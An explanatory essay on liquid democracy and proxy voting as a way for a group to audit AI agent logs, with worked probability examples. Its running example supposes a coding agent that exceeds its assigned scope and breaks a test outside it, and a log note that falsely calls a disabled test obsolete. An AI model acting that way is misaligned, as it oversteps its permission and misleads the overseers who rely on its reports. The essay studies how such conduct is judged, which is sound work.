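# Collective Human Oversight of AI Through Delegated Expert Proxies

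## What does it mean to delegate a judgement about an AI system's behaviour?

In delegated oversight of AI, a group judges what an AI system did, and some members hand their votes to others who know more about the matter. The member who hands over a vote is the principal, and whoever votes in the principal's place is the proxy. A proxy is usually a person but can also be an AI system, either an AI rater, which judges behaviour against a standard, or an AI representative, which is meant to vote as one particular person would. The theory comes from the study of voting, where it is known as proxy voting and liquid democracy, and most of it concerns parties, parliaments and online communities. Here, members vote on an oversight question, which is a question about a particular piece of AI behaviour.

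Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code without a person approving each step. An employee asks it to speed up the payments module without changing anything outside it. By morning the module is faster, but a test in another folder no longer runs. The agent has left a log of several hundred lines, with its commands, file changes and the notes it wrote while working. Fifteen people must decide from this log whether the agent deliberately went beyond its scope. Three are security engineers, who read such logs most weeks. The other twelve work in product management, design, law, finance and customer support.

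Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses the term post-hoc auditing for reconstructing an agent's actions after the fact. It treats this separately from monitoring an agent while it runs and from setting its task and permissions beforehand. The fifteen in the invented case are auditors in this sense, because they can no longer change what the agent did and can only try to give an accurate account of it.

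### Five ways for fifteen people to decide

The fifteen colleagues could vote directly, each casting one vote of equal weight, so eight votes would settle the matter. *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) describes what tends to go wrong with this in politics. Citizens who study every issue duplicate one another's work and have time for little else, while those who vote without studying produce results that are close to random or follow the simplest publicity campaign. The twelve colleagues who can't yet read the log face the same choice on a small scale. They can spend a morning learning to read it, or vote based on what someone else told them.

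Those who feel unsure could abstain instead. If nine of the twelve abstain, the engineers hold half of the six remaining votes, and nobody has to spend any extra time. But people would then be choosing whether to vote by how confident they feel, and a confident voter may still misread the log. Green-Armytage adds that some groups are likely to be under-represented when only a few people vote. Abstainers also give up all influence, including any say in which of the remaining voters deserves more trust.

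A fixed expert committee would consist of the three engineers and decide by two votes out of three. This is simple, and everyone knows whose judgement it was. But the committee's membership stays the same when the subject changes. If next month's question is whether a chatbot gave a customer legal advice, the company lawyer probably knows more than all three engineers, but the other members cannot move their votes to her.

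Each of the twelve can either vote on this log or name a proxy for this question only, and may name someone else next month. Green-Armytage's own version involves the principal more than the word "delegate" suggests. The principal sees how the proxy voted, copies that vote onto his own ballot and casts it himself, so the proxy is in effect advising him how to vote.

Liquid democracy also lets a proxy pass votes on to another proxy. In Green-Armytage's *Direct Democracy by Delegable Proxy* (2005), proxies can pass a vote on any number of times, and voters can name different proxies for different issues while voting directly on the rest. The argument for passing votes on is that people often do not know an expert but do know someone who does. For example, a customer-support worker who has never met a security engineer can give her vote to a product manager who works with security engineers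 every day and can pass it on to one of them.

It took more than a century to combine these permissions. In 1884 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed that parliamentary candidates should own the votes they received and be free to transfer them to other candidates. Voters could not redirect their votes themselves or decide issues. Behrens (2017), in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, traces the idea from Dodgson to Gordon Tullock, who suggested in 1967 that citizens might either vote "by wire" themselves or choose a representative whose voting weight would equal his number of supporters. Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, wanted citizens to vote on legislation themselves or through a proxy. By Behrens's account, he imagined a computer console in every home and proxies whom voters could dismiss from one hour to the next.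 In 1995 Rob Lanphier proposed separate "stewards" for separate subjects, whom a voter could override on a single decision. Behrens thinks Bryan Ford may have been the first to let proxies delegate further, in 2002. The name "liquid democracy" seems to come from a user called "sayke" on a now-defunct wiki, according to *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2018), which adds that the term has no standard definition. Behrens and three colleagues released the software LiquidFeedback in 2009, and the Berlin branch of the German Pirate Party began to use it in January 2010, according to LiquidFeedback's own history.

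### How delegated votes add up

In the group of fifteen, Ruth and Marek are security engineers. Paul, the product manager, delegates to Ruth, and Dana from customer support delegates to Paul. Otto, a designer, delegates to Marek. Lena and Jonas, both in finance, delegate to each other. The remaining eight people, including the third engineer, delegate to nobody and cast their own votes.

- Dana → Paul → Ruth
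- Otto → Marek
- Lena → Jonas → Lena

Voting theorists call such a picture a delegation graph. A path through it, like the one from Dana to Ruth, is a chain. A proxy's weight is the number of votes they cast, including their own, so Ruth has a weight of 3 and Marek a weight of 2. Lena and Jonas form a cycle because the path from either of them leads back to its start. If neither of them votes, nobody is at the end of the path to cast their two votes, so the group decides with thirteen votes instead of fifteen.

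Suppose Paul reads the log after all and votes. His ballot overrides his delegation, and Dana's vote stops with him.

| Who votes | Ruth | Marek | Paul | Lena | The other eight | Votes that nobody casts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Marek and the eight | 3 | 2 | – | – | 8 | 2 |
| The same, and Paul | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 8 | 2 |
| The same, and Paul and Lena | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Dana may not like this, since she had perhaps counted on an engineer and has ended up with a product manager. If she notices, she can name Ruth directly or vote herself.

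*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) distinguishes two ways a principal can take back a vote in LiquidFeedback. In a recall, a principal who has lost confidence in the proxy deliberately cancels the delegation. Suspension happens automatically whenever the principal votes, and it leaves the delegation in force for everything else. Paul has suspended his delegation to Ruth for this log, and next week she will vote for him again unless he votes himself. Members can also set a general proxy, a different one for a policy area and another for a single issue, and the software applies the most specific choice.

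How much a cycle matters depends on which of these pictures applies. Where members must either vote or delegate, votes that enter a cycle are permanently lost. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2018) therefore treats anyone whose delegation ends in a cycle as no better represented than by a coin toss. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) models the other picture, in which a delegation is a standing fallback that takes effect only when the principal does not vote. Each voter takes part in a given election with some fixed probability, and a vote goes to the first person on its path who takes part. The chance that it ends with a particular person is therefore that person's probability of voting multiplied by the probability that everyone earlier on the path abstains.

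If Dana votes on 20% of oversight questions, Paul on 50% and Ruth on 90%, then Paul casts Dana's vote in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases, Ruth casts it in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36%, and nobody casts it in the remaining 4%. Dana's vote therefore reflects the judgement of Paul, the product manager, more often than that of Ruth, the engineer, even though Ruth almost always votes. The cycle between Lena and Jonas looks rather sensible by the same calculation. If each votes on 70% of questions, naming each other cuts the share of questions on which Lena's vote goes unused from 30% to 9%. That figure assumes that their absences are independent, and it will be higher for two people from the same department who both dislike reading logs.

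Brill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, voters who choose their fallbacks strategically will form cycles. In their model, voters have positions on a line of opinion and want a proxy whose position is close to their own. This is a reasonable picture of politics, but it fits the log less well because the principals there need a proxy who can read it.

### What a verdict can be right about

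A voter's competence is the probability that the voter answers a given question correctly. It varies by question, so an engineer might be right 80% of the time about what a log shows and no better than chance about contract law. Group accuracy is the probability that the group's final decision is correct. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, use the standard set-up, in which one of two options is correct and group accuracy is the probability that the majority picks it.

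If each of the three engineers on the fixed committee has a competence of 0.8 and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The committee's majority verdict is therefore correct about 90% of the time. Whether that beats a vote of all fifteen depends on how competent the other twelve are and whether people tend to make the same mistakes.

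All of this presupposes a ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on what the voters think. The question "Did the agent disable the test?" has one, because the agent either changed the file or did not. The question "Should an agent refuse when a user asks it to disable a test?" may not have one. Two people can agree about every line of the log and still answer it differently, because one cares more that agents do as their users say and the other cares more about the customers whose payments the test protects. It is far from obvious that any fact makes one of them mistaken.

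The fifteen have a harder question than either of these because it includes the word "deliberately". Part of the question is factual. The log may contain a note in which the agent restated the limit on its scope before it opened the other folder, and an engineer is more likely to find that note and understand what came after it. (How far such notes reflect what actually produced the behaviour is another factual question, and a difficult one.) But the group has to decide how much the log must show before the word "deliberately" applies. If they vote before deciding this, some of them will disagree about the verdict while agreeing about the facts, and skill with logs won't resolve that disagreement.

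Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos's survey of 38 papers, *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, divides the mathematical models in much the same way. In epistemic models, there is a truth to find and people delegate to those they think are better informed. In preferential models, voters only have preferences, over the outcomes or over one another. The survey also separates models in which delegations evolve over time from models of a single vote. Every epistemic model it covers follows the process through to the decision, but none of the evolving models does, so no model in the survey has both a truth to find and delegations that change over time. A group that audits an agent week after week would have both.

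Expertise can still help on a question of value. Green-Armytage points out that people can be clear about their values without knowing which vote expresses them. In his example of tax reform, a voter may know how much equality she wants but not know what a given bill would do. Similarly, someone who wants cautious agents may not know whether a rule against disabling tests would also block routine maintenance, and an engineer could tell her.

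What she must also ask is whether the engineer wants what she wants. Bloembergen and colleagues have a formula for this. In their model each voter has her own right answer, which she knows only imperfectly. Let *q* be the probability that the proxy votes for the answer that is right for the proxy, and *p* the probability that the same answer is right for the principal. The principal's vote then goes to her own right answer with probability

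*q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*).

On a question of fact, everyone has the same right answer, so *p* is 1 and the proxy votes correctly for the principal with probability *q*. On a question of value, *p* is lower. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.7, the proxy votes for the principal's right answer with probability 0.66, so a principal who would find that answer alone 70% of the time should keep her vote. When *p* is 0.5, even a perfect expert votes for her right answer only half the time.

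In the formula, "accuracy" now means faithfulness to one person's values, so fifteen people may have fifteen different right answers. A majority decision can be fair to those people, or well informed, but it cannot be correct in the way that a majority can be correct about the file. *Human-AI Complementarity*, an Alignment Forum post about combining human and AI judgement in oversight, makes a similar concession in a reply to a commenter, granting that the word "accuracy" may mislead in this context and suggesting instead that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values".

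The distinction causes trouble for a popular argument that the public, rather than a panel of experts, should decide which norms AI systems follow. Its supporters appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority of a group of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, doubt that real voters are independent and make two further objections. The first is that experts can use the theorem too, by voting among themselves. The second, more fundamental objection is that the theorem requires an objective fact for the majority to be right about, while a main motive for consulting the public was that nobody knows whether such facts exist for norms. Someone who argues for a public vote because of that uncertainty, and then defends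 the vote as a way to find the truth, seems to be assuming what she has just put in doubt.

Steingrüber and Baum are right to say only that the two assumptions "might be in tension". Someone can be unsure whether there is a moral fact and still think that, if there is one, a large vote is a good way to find it. But this is a much weaker reason to hold a public vote, so the case for one depends mostly on other arguments, such as the claim that people should have a say in rules that bind them. Uncertainty about moral facts doesn't affect the question of whether the agent disabled the test.

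### Why oversight invites delegation

*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* observes that pure direct democracy rarely works in groups larger than tens or at most hundreds of people, because the number of decisions grows with the community while each citizen's time does not. By that measure, fifteen people should manage. With AI systems, however, the number of things to judge grows with the number of agents and the speed at which they work, even if the group stays small. Data & Society notes that agents move fast and act across many systems at once. If one log takes forty minutes to read, a properly informed direct vote takes the fifteen people ten hours of work in total, and a vote in which only the engineers read the log takes two. The company might accept ten hours for one log, but it will not do so for every log its agents produce. The logs are also technical enough that most of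 the other twelve would learn little from forty minutes of reading.

The people who judge also make mistakes that more time would not prevent. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in human judgements of AI output. Developers use such judgements to train the next version of a model, so an error can affect that version too. Delegation can help with limited attention, but it is less clear that it reduces the other sources of error, since engineers also have blind spots.

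Delegating to save effort can make a group's votes less accurate. In the model of Bloembergen and colleagues, a person who votes directly receives her own accuracy minus the effort of voting, while a person who delegates receives the proxy's accuracy with no effort deducted. Suppose a voter has a competence of 0.75 on a question of fact and counts the effort of spending a morning with the log as 0.1. Voting is then worth 0.65 to her, so she does better to delegate to a colleague whose competence is 0.7, even though this gives the group a less well-informed vote.

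## When does a vote through experts beat a vote by everyone?

A voter who delegates to a better-informed colleague improves her own vote but may make the group's decision worse. Many weak judgements can combine into a strong one, and a group loses that advantage when it hands all its votes to a few experts. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how large the advantage can be, and his jury theorem gives the accuracy of a direct vote, which delegation has to exceed.

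### Condorcet's jury theorem

For a choice between two options, the theorem as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it assumes that all voters have the same competence *p*, which is greater than one half. It also assumes that their votes are independent, so learning that Ruth voted correctly gives no clue as to whether Paul did. With an odd number *n* of voters, the majority is then correct with probability

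*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*, so each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which a majority is right. Condorcet concluded that this probability rises toward 1 as the group grows. If everyone has a competence of 0.55, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 15 voters, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001.

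If each voter is independently right 55% of the time, the share of correct votes settles near 55% as the group grows, so the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the share settles near 45%, and the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows. It is right 35% of the time with 15 voters, 16% with 101 and less than 0.1% with 1,001. For this reason, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) write in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, a study of how to weight the advice of experts, that the theorem "rests on a knife's edge".

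Real voters differ in competence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises later proofs that, given independence and some mild conditions, the probability that the majority is correct still approaches one as the group grows if average competence stays above one half. If the average stays below one half, that probability approaches zero.

A voter who guesses at random is right half the time, so a voter has to be misled to do worse than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. Similarly, an agent's log might include a note that falsely calls the disabled test obsolete. A layperson would probably believe the note, while an engineer might check when the test last caught a fault. The same layperson could judge 55% of all logs correctly but well under half of those with misleading notes, so a voter's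 average accuracy on past questions may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the current one.

### Fifteen people, then a hundred and one

Suppose that each of the three engineers judges the log correctly with probability 0.70, which is more cautious than the 0.8 in the earlier example, and each of the twelve laypeople with probability 0.55. Suppose also that the fifteen have agreed on what "deliberately" requires, so that the question has a correct answer, and that their errors are independent. A direct vote is right if at least eight people are right, so the number of laypeople who must be right depends on how many engineers are.

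| Engineers who are right | Probability | Laypeople who must also be right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | at least 5 | 0.888 |
| 2 | 0.441 | at least 6 | 0.739 |
| 1 | 0.189 | at least 7 | 0.527 |
| 0 | 0.027 | at least 8 | 0.304 |

Multiplying the two probabilities in each row and adding the products gives 0.739, so a direct vote is right about 74% of the time.

If the twelve delegate instead, the proxies decide by weighted majority, as in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (2021). If the twelve spread their votes evenly, each engineer has a weight of 5, any two can outvote the third, and the group is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. If all twelve choose Ruth, she alone decides, and the group is right with probability 0.7. So delegation beats the direct vote when the twelve spread their votes evenly over the three engineers, but loses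 to it when they all choose the same one.

The result also depends on how many laypeople there are and how good they are. In the next table, the three engineers are the same as before and everyone else delegates evenly to them.

| Group | Lay competence | Direct vote | Vote through the three engineers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people | 0.55 | 73.9% | 78.4% | +4.5 points |
| 15 people | 0.60 | 83.2% | 78.4% | −4.8 points |
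| 101 people | 0.55 | 86.5% | 78.4% | −8.1 points |
| 101 people | 0.48 | 39.3% | 78.4% | +39.1 points |

In the group of fifteen, delegating to the experts beats the direct vote when laypeople are right 55% of the time but loses to it when they are right 60% of the time, and the two methods tie at about 57%. In the group of 101 they tie at about 53%. The tie point moves towards 50% as the group grows further, because a large enough crowd of people who are even slightly better than chance will beat any three fallible experts. If laypeople are right only 48% of the time, a larger crowd makes the direct vote less accurate. In the group of 101, the 98 laypeople then outvote the three engineers so often that the direct vote is less accurate than a coin toss.

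Proxies therefore help most where lay judgement is systematically wrong or the group is small. A company will find it hard to tell which row of the table applies to it, because distinguishing a competence of 0.48 from one of 0.55 in a single person with reasonable confidence takes around two hundred questions with known answers. Checking whether a log contains anything that would fool a layperson is probably easier, but it requires someone who can read the log.

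### Better votes, but fewer of them

In the group of fifteen, delegation helps by raising the average competence behind a vote from 0.58 to 0.70, but hurts by reducing the number of independent judgements from fifteen to three.

The two effects compete when laypeople who are each right 55% of the time join the three engineers, whose majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Adding two laypeople lowers the group's accuracy to 75.2%, and adding eight lowers it to its minimum of about 73.5%. Accuracy then rises as the group grows, reaching 73.9% at fifteen members and matching the engineers alone at about forty. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* describes this pattern, in which accuracy falls at first because weaker voters dilute the group, and notes that some groups may therefore have an optimal committee size.

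*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025), a Stanford law professor's study of online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, gives a simple test for when new voters are safe to add. The test comes from earlier work by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan and uses a voter's odds of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the voter is right. Adding two independent voters to a majority vote of odd size always helps if the product of their odds exceeds the odds of the most competent person already voting. If that person is an engineer who is right 70% of the time, the engineer's odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, so two laypeople pass the test if each is right more than about 60.4% of the time. They fail it if each is right only 55% of the time. Strnad also proves that repeatedly adding voters who are only barely better than chance can push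 a group's accuracy down almost to one half.

When the proxies have unequal weights, counting them overstates how many judgements the group is using. A better count is the effective number of votes,

*n*ₑ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The formula comes from the random variation in the weighted share of correct votes. If all voters are equally competent, that share varies exactly as much as it would among *n*ₑ voters with one vote each. For three engineers with a weight of 5 each, *n*ₑ is 15²/75 = 3. In the earlier example, Ruth had a weight of 3, Marek had 2 and eight colleagues each cast only their own vote, so the thirteen votes gave an *n*ₑ of 13²/21, or about 8.

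This gives a rough score for comparing any two arrangements. One half is subtracted from the weighted average competence of the voters, and the difference is multiplied by the square root of *n*ₑ. For the fifteen, a direct vote scores 0.08 × √15 = 0.31 and the three engineers score 0.20 × √3 = 0.35, so the engineers do better. If lay competence is 0.60, the direct vote scores 0.46. The 101 people score 0.55 when lay competence is 0.55 and −0.14 when it is 0.48. These scores rank all the cases in the table correctly.

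In very small groups, though, the effective number can mislead. Suppose that the twelve delegations give the engineers weights of 7, 5 and 3. Any two engineers can still outvote the third, so the group remains right 78.4% of the time. If one of Marek's principals moves to Ruth, the weights become 8, 4 and 3. The effective number falls only from 2.7 to 2.5, but Ruth now decides alone and accuracy drops to 70%. *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (2021) shows more generally that, when voters are equally competent, equal weights give the highest accuracy, and unequal weights do just as well as long as no minority of the voters can outweigh the rest. On a small panel, the main thing to check is therefore whether anyone holds more than half of the votes.

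A large group can lose far more from concentrating its votes. Strnad imagines 3,000 voters with a competence of about 0.525 and one expert with a competence of about 0.731. If they all vote, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. If each of the 3,000 delegates to someone more competent, all the votes go to the expert. This raises the competence behind each delegated vote by about twenty points, but the group is now right only 73.1% of the time. According to Strnad, both theoretical and empirical work point to this danger of over-delegation, and Kahng and colleagues proved that no rule in a broad class of delegation rules can exclude it and still offer a benefit.

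Having few votes also makes a verdict more sensitive to how the votes split. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for this. If all voters have competence *p* and the majority wins by *d* votes, the majority is correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ).

When fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. The difference is larger on the panel of three engineers. They agree in 37% of cases, and then they are right 93% of the time. In the other 63% they split two to one, and the verdict is no more reliable than one engineer's opinion. A company that disciplines a supplier or shuts down an agent because of the panel's verdict would want to know whether the engineers agreed or split, and it couldn't tell from a report that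 said only "the experts found."

### How much weight an expert deserves

The group can do better than either a direct vote, which counts an engineer and a layperson equally, or full delegation, which ignores the layperson. Suppose that only Ruth and four laypeople vote, and that Ruth thinks the agent deliberately went beyond its scope while the four think it did not. The probability that Ruth is right and the four are wrong is 0.70 × 0.45⁴ = 0.0287, and the probability that she is wrong and they are right is 0.30 × 0.55⁴ = 0.0275. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the group should slightly favor Ruth's. If a fifth layperson also disagreed with her, the group should favor the laypeople's answer instead.

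The best rule makes this comparison for every possible split of the group and sides with the more probable camp. That amounts to multiplying the odds of everyone on each side, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each voter's optimal weight is therefore

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Strnad credits the proof to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. An engineer with a competence of 0.70 has a weight of 0.85 and a layperson with 0.55 has a weight of 0.20, so an engineer counts for a little more than four laypeople. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. A voter who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so the group should count her vote for the other side. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that this makes sense for a sensor that has drifted out of calibration, but they hope that jurors and reviewers are not so reliably wrong. It would also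 be difficult to tell ninety-eight colleagues that the company will reverse their votes.

When lay competence is 0.55, the fifteen voters are right 79.4% of the time with optimal weights, 78.4% if they delegate fully to the three engineers, and 73.9% if they vote directly. Full delegation therefore captures most of the possible improvement over the direct vote, and discarding the other twelve opinions lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. When lay competence is 0.60, the optimal weights give 84.3% and the direct vote gives 83.2%, but delegation stays at 78.4% because it ignores the information in the lay votes.

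*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) states that for the formula's weights to be optimal, each voter's competence on this kind of question must be known and the voters' errors must be independent. If the engineers tend to make the same mistakes, for instance, their weights should be lower. The formula doesn't depend on who is voting, so it is useful for AI raters too. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for combining the answers of several language models, and shows that a plain majority is the best rule when all the models are equally accurate.

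Most groups can't know their experts' competences exactly, but a rough estimate may be enough. Abramowitz and colleagues consider five experts with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority of them is right 82% of the time. Under the optimal weights, the best expert outweighs the other four together, so the group is right 90% of the time. They then derive the weights from a judge who is right only 60% of the time and who estimates each expert's competence as the probability that the expert agrees with her. She badly underrates the best expert, at 0.58 instead of 0.9, but with her weights the group is still right 89.8% of the time.

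Her weights work because she still ranks the experts in the right order and sees that all of them are better than chance. A judge who is wrong more often than right would reverse the order. The twelve principals are in effect judges of the engineers when they choose their proxies. They can probably choose well without measuring anyone's competence, as long as they can tell an engineer who reads logs well from one who merely sounds sure. But it isn't obvious that people who can't read a log can do that.

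### Abstaining instead

If the twelve abstain, each of the three engineers has one vote, any two of them decide, and the group is right 78.4% of the time, the same as when the twelve votes are spread evenly. Strnad makes the general point that abstaining has the same effect on the outcome as dividing one's vote among those who do vote, in proportion to the votes they already cast. With abstention, nobody has to pick a proxy, and no engineer can end up with most of the votes because she is popular.

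Abstaining also requires less knowledge than transferring votes. Strnad shows that to transfer votes optimally, a principal generally has to know who will vote, how many votes each of them will cast and how competent each of them is. To abstain optimally, she mainly has to know her own competence. He proves that if voters may use only part of their votes, and each uses a part proportional to her own log-odds weight, the group reaches the optimal weights with no coordination beyond an agreed scale. In the company, everyone might receive 100 points. If the engineers used all of theirs and the laypeople used 24 each, the group would reach the optimal rule's 79.4%. This result assumes that all voters want the correct answer and can judge their own competence precisely, which Strnad calls very strong assumptions.

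An agreement to abstain can make the vote less accurate if only some laypeople keep it. In the earlier case, nine of the twelve abstain. If the three who vote feel confident but are no better informed than the rest, and ties are settled by a coin toss, a vote by these three and the engineers is right 72.7% of the time, which is less than if all fifteen had voted. The three laypeople have enough votes to deny the engineers a majority but are too few for their errors to cancel out.

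*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) has voters decide whether to vote based on their track record rather than a feeling of confidence. In its model, each voter answers a series of practice questions and learns after each one whether she was right. She updates an estimate of her own competence as she goes, and votes on the final question only if she is sure enough that her competence exceeds a critical level, usually one half. For example, a voter who starts with no view of her own competence and gets three out of five practice questions right should be about 66% sure that she is better than chance. She votes if the required certainty is 50% and abstains if it is 75%.

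Karge proves that such a group approaches certainty as it grows, as in Condorcet's theorem, under two conditions besides independence. The average competence of all members, including those who end up abstaining, must stay above one half by some margin. The rule also must not be so strict that competent members almost never vote. For a group of a given size he derives a minimum accuracy,

1 − exp(−*M*² / 2*S*).

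*M* is the expected margin of correct over incorrect votes, which is the sum of (2*p* − 1) × *v* over all members, where *v* is the probability that the member votes. *S* is the sum of (*T* − 1)(2*p* − 1)² + 4 over all members, where *T* is the number of rounds including the final vote. For the fifteen colleagues with 19 practice rounds, *M* is at most 2.4 and *S* is 71.4, so the minimum accuracy that the formula guarantees is at most 4%. The true accuracy is far higher, and Karge says that the formula gives a worst-case bound, but the guarantee is of little use to a committee.

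His simulations are more encouraging. Half of the simulated voters had a competence of 0.35 and half had 0.75, with 19 practice rounds before the vote. Groups that used the rule did better than groups in which everyone voted, even when the competent voters began by underestimating themselves and the incompetent ones by overestimating themselves. Accuracy fell only when the rule became so strict that many of the better voters stayed silent too. A group of fifty such voters is right about 73% of the time if everyone votes, and would be right 99.7% of the time if only the better half voted.

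Unlike the weaker half of this population, the twelve colleagues are slightly better than chance. With the critical level at one half, laypeople who knew their competence was 0.55 would be entitled to vote, so all fifteen people would vote and the group would again be right 74% of the time. At that level, the rule excludes people who do worse than chance but keeps those who dilute the vote. Karge's model allows a higher critical level, but voters would then need enough practice to tell whether their competence was 0.55 or 0.70. Suppose the company lets people vote only if they have judged at least 13 of 20 practice logs correctly. Each engineer has a 77% chance of passing and each layperson a 25% chance, so on average about two engineers and three laypeople would qualify. At forty minutes a log, each of the fifteen would spend more than thirteen hours practising, and someone would first have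 to establish what the agent did in each log.

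## Can any way of choosing proxies promise to do no worse than direct voting?

In the examples so far, delegation made some groups more accurate and others less. A group that wants to delegate routinely would like a guarantee that holds whoever its members are and whomever they know. Kahng and colleagues proved, in work first published in 2018, that a large class of delegation rules cannot provide such a guarantee.

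In their model, each voter has a fixed competence and votes independently. The voters form a social network, and each can delegate only to a neighbour (someone she knows) who is more competent than she is. This favours delegation, since nobody picks a worse proxy and no cycle can form. A delegation rule gives the probability that a voter delegates to each eligible neighbour. The rule is local if these probabilities depend only on her own neighbourhood. In the proof below, she knows how many neighbours she has and which of them are more competent than she is, but not anyone's exact competence.

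A rule's gain is the group's accuracy with delegation minus its accuracy under direct voting. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two properties that a good rule should have. A rule does no harm if, for every ε > 0, there is a group size beyond which its gain never falls below −ε, whatever the network and the competences. It has positive gain if, for some fixed γ > 0, at least one group of every large enough size gains γ or more. A rule that has everyone vote directly does no harm but always has zero gain. Kahng and colleagues proved that no local rule has both properties.

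### The star network

A star is a network in which one person, the centre, knows everybody, and everybody else knows only the centre. Suppose the centre is right 65% of the time and the others 60% of the time. If they all vote, the majority is right 79% of the time in a group of 15 and 98% of the time in a group of 101. In a group of 1,001, it is wrong less than once in a billion votes. If everyone delegates to the centre, the group is right 65% of the time, whatever its size. In the largest group, this lowers accuracy by 35 percentage points, through the same over-delegation that Strnad warns about.

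A more cautious rule might have people delegate only some of the time. Suppose that a voter who knows one person, and knows that this person is better, delegates with probability *q*. In a star of *n* people, about *qn* votes go to the centre and about (1 − *q*)*n* people vote for themselves. If those people have competence *p* and the centre is wrong, the number of correct votes is about

(1 − *q*) × *p* × *n*.

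This is less than half the group whenever *p* is below 1/(2(1 − *q*)), which is always above one half. So there is always a *p* for which a large direct vote is almost certainly right, but the vote with delegation is wrong whenever the centre is wrong. If only one person in ten delegates, this happens at *p* = 0.55, because 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. The voters can't avoid this by delegating only when *p* is higher, because they don't see *p*.

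Under some rules, a voter never delegates when she knows only one person, but sometimes does when she knows, say, five people and two of them are better than she is. Such a rule fails on a network with five centres, two better than the ordinary voters and three worse, where each ordinary voter knows all five centres and nobody else. The ordinary voters then sometimes delegate, so a fixed share of all votes goes to the two better centres, who have to vote because everyone they know is worse than they are. The three worse centres may delegate too, but three votes make no difference in a large group. There is a fixed probability that both better centres are wrong, and if *p* is close enough to one half, the group is then wrong as well, however large it is.

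The same construction works for any number of neighbours. A rule with positive gain must sometimes have somebody delegate, so every such rule does harm in some network of this kind.

### Should voters look for someone better informed?

Kahng and colleagues assumed that people should delegate to those who know more. Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, argued that this can be the wrong aim. Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reproduce two of their examples to answer them.

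The first example could have 201 voters, of whom 100 know nobody and are always wrong. The other 101 form a star whose centre is right 98% of the time and whose other members are each right 99% of the time. A majority needs 101 votes, so direct voting succeeds only if every member of the star is right, which happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.98, or 36%. If the other members all delegate to the centre, the group is right 98% of the time, even though the centre is slightly less accurate than they are. Delegation helps here because a single mistake in the star tips the result, and at least one member is wrong in most direct votes, whereas after delegation the whole star is wrong together in only 2% of cases.

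The second example has five voters, two of whom delegate. If both choose the best-informed person they can, she holds three of the five votes and the group is right 70% of the time. If one of them chooses a less competent proxy instead, nobody holds a majority and the group is right 85% of the time. The fifteen colleagues lost accuracy in the same way when Ruth held eight votes.

Caragiannis and Micha also proved that finding the delegations that make the group most accurate is NP-hard, and that even getting reasonably close is hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the amount of computation becoming impractical as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They asked why voters acting separately should find good delegations if a central planner can't. The difficulty concerns large networks. If each of the twelve laypeople either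 votes or picks one of the three engineers, there are 4¹², or about 17 million, arrangements, and a laptop could check them all if somebody knew everyone's competence.

Their third objection is psychological. A voter with a competence of 10% is in effect 90% sure of the wrong answer, so a neighbour with a competence of 70% will look badly misinformed to her. Caragiannis and Micha therefore assumed that people choose proxies who confirm their hunch. Voters with a competence above 50% then delegate to someone more competent, and those below 50% delegate to someone even less competent.

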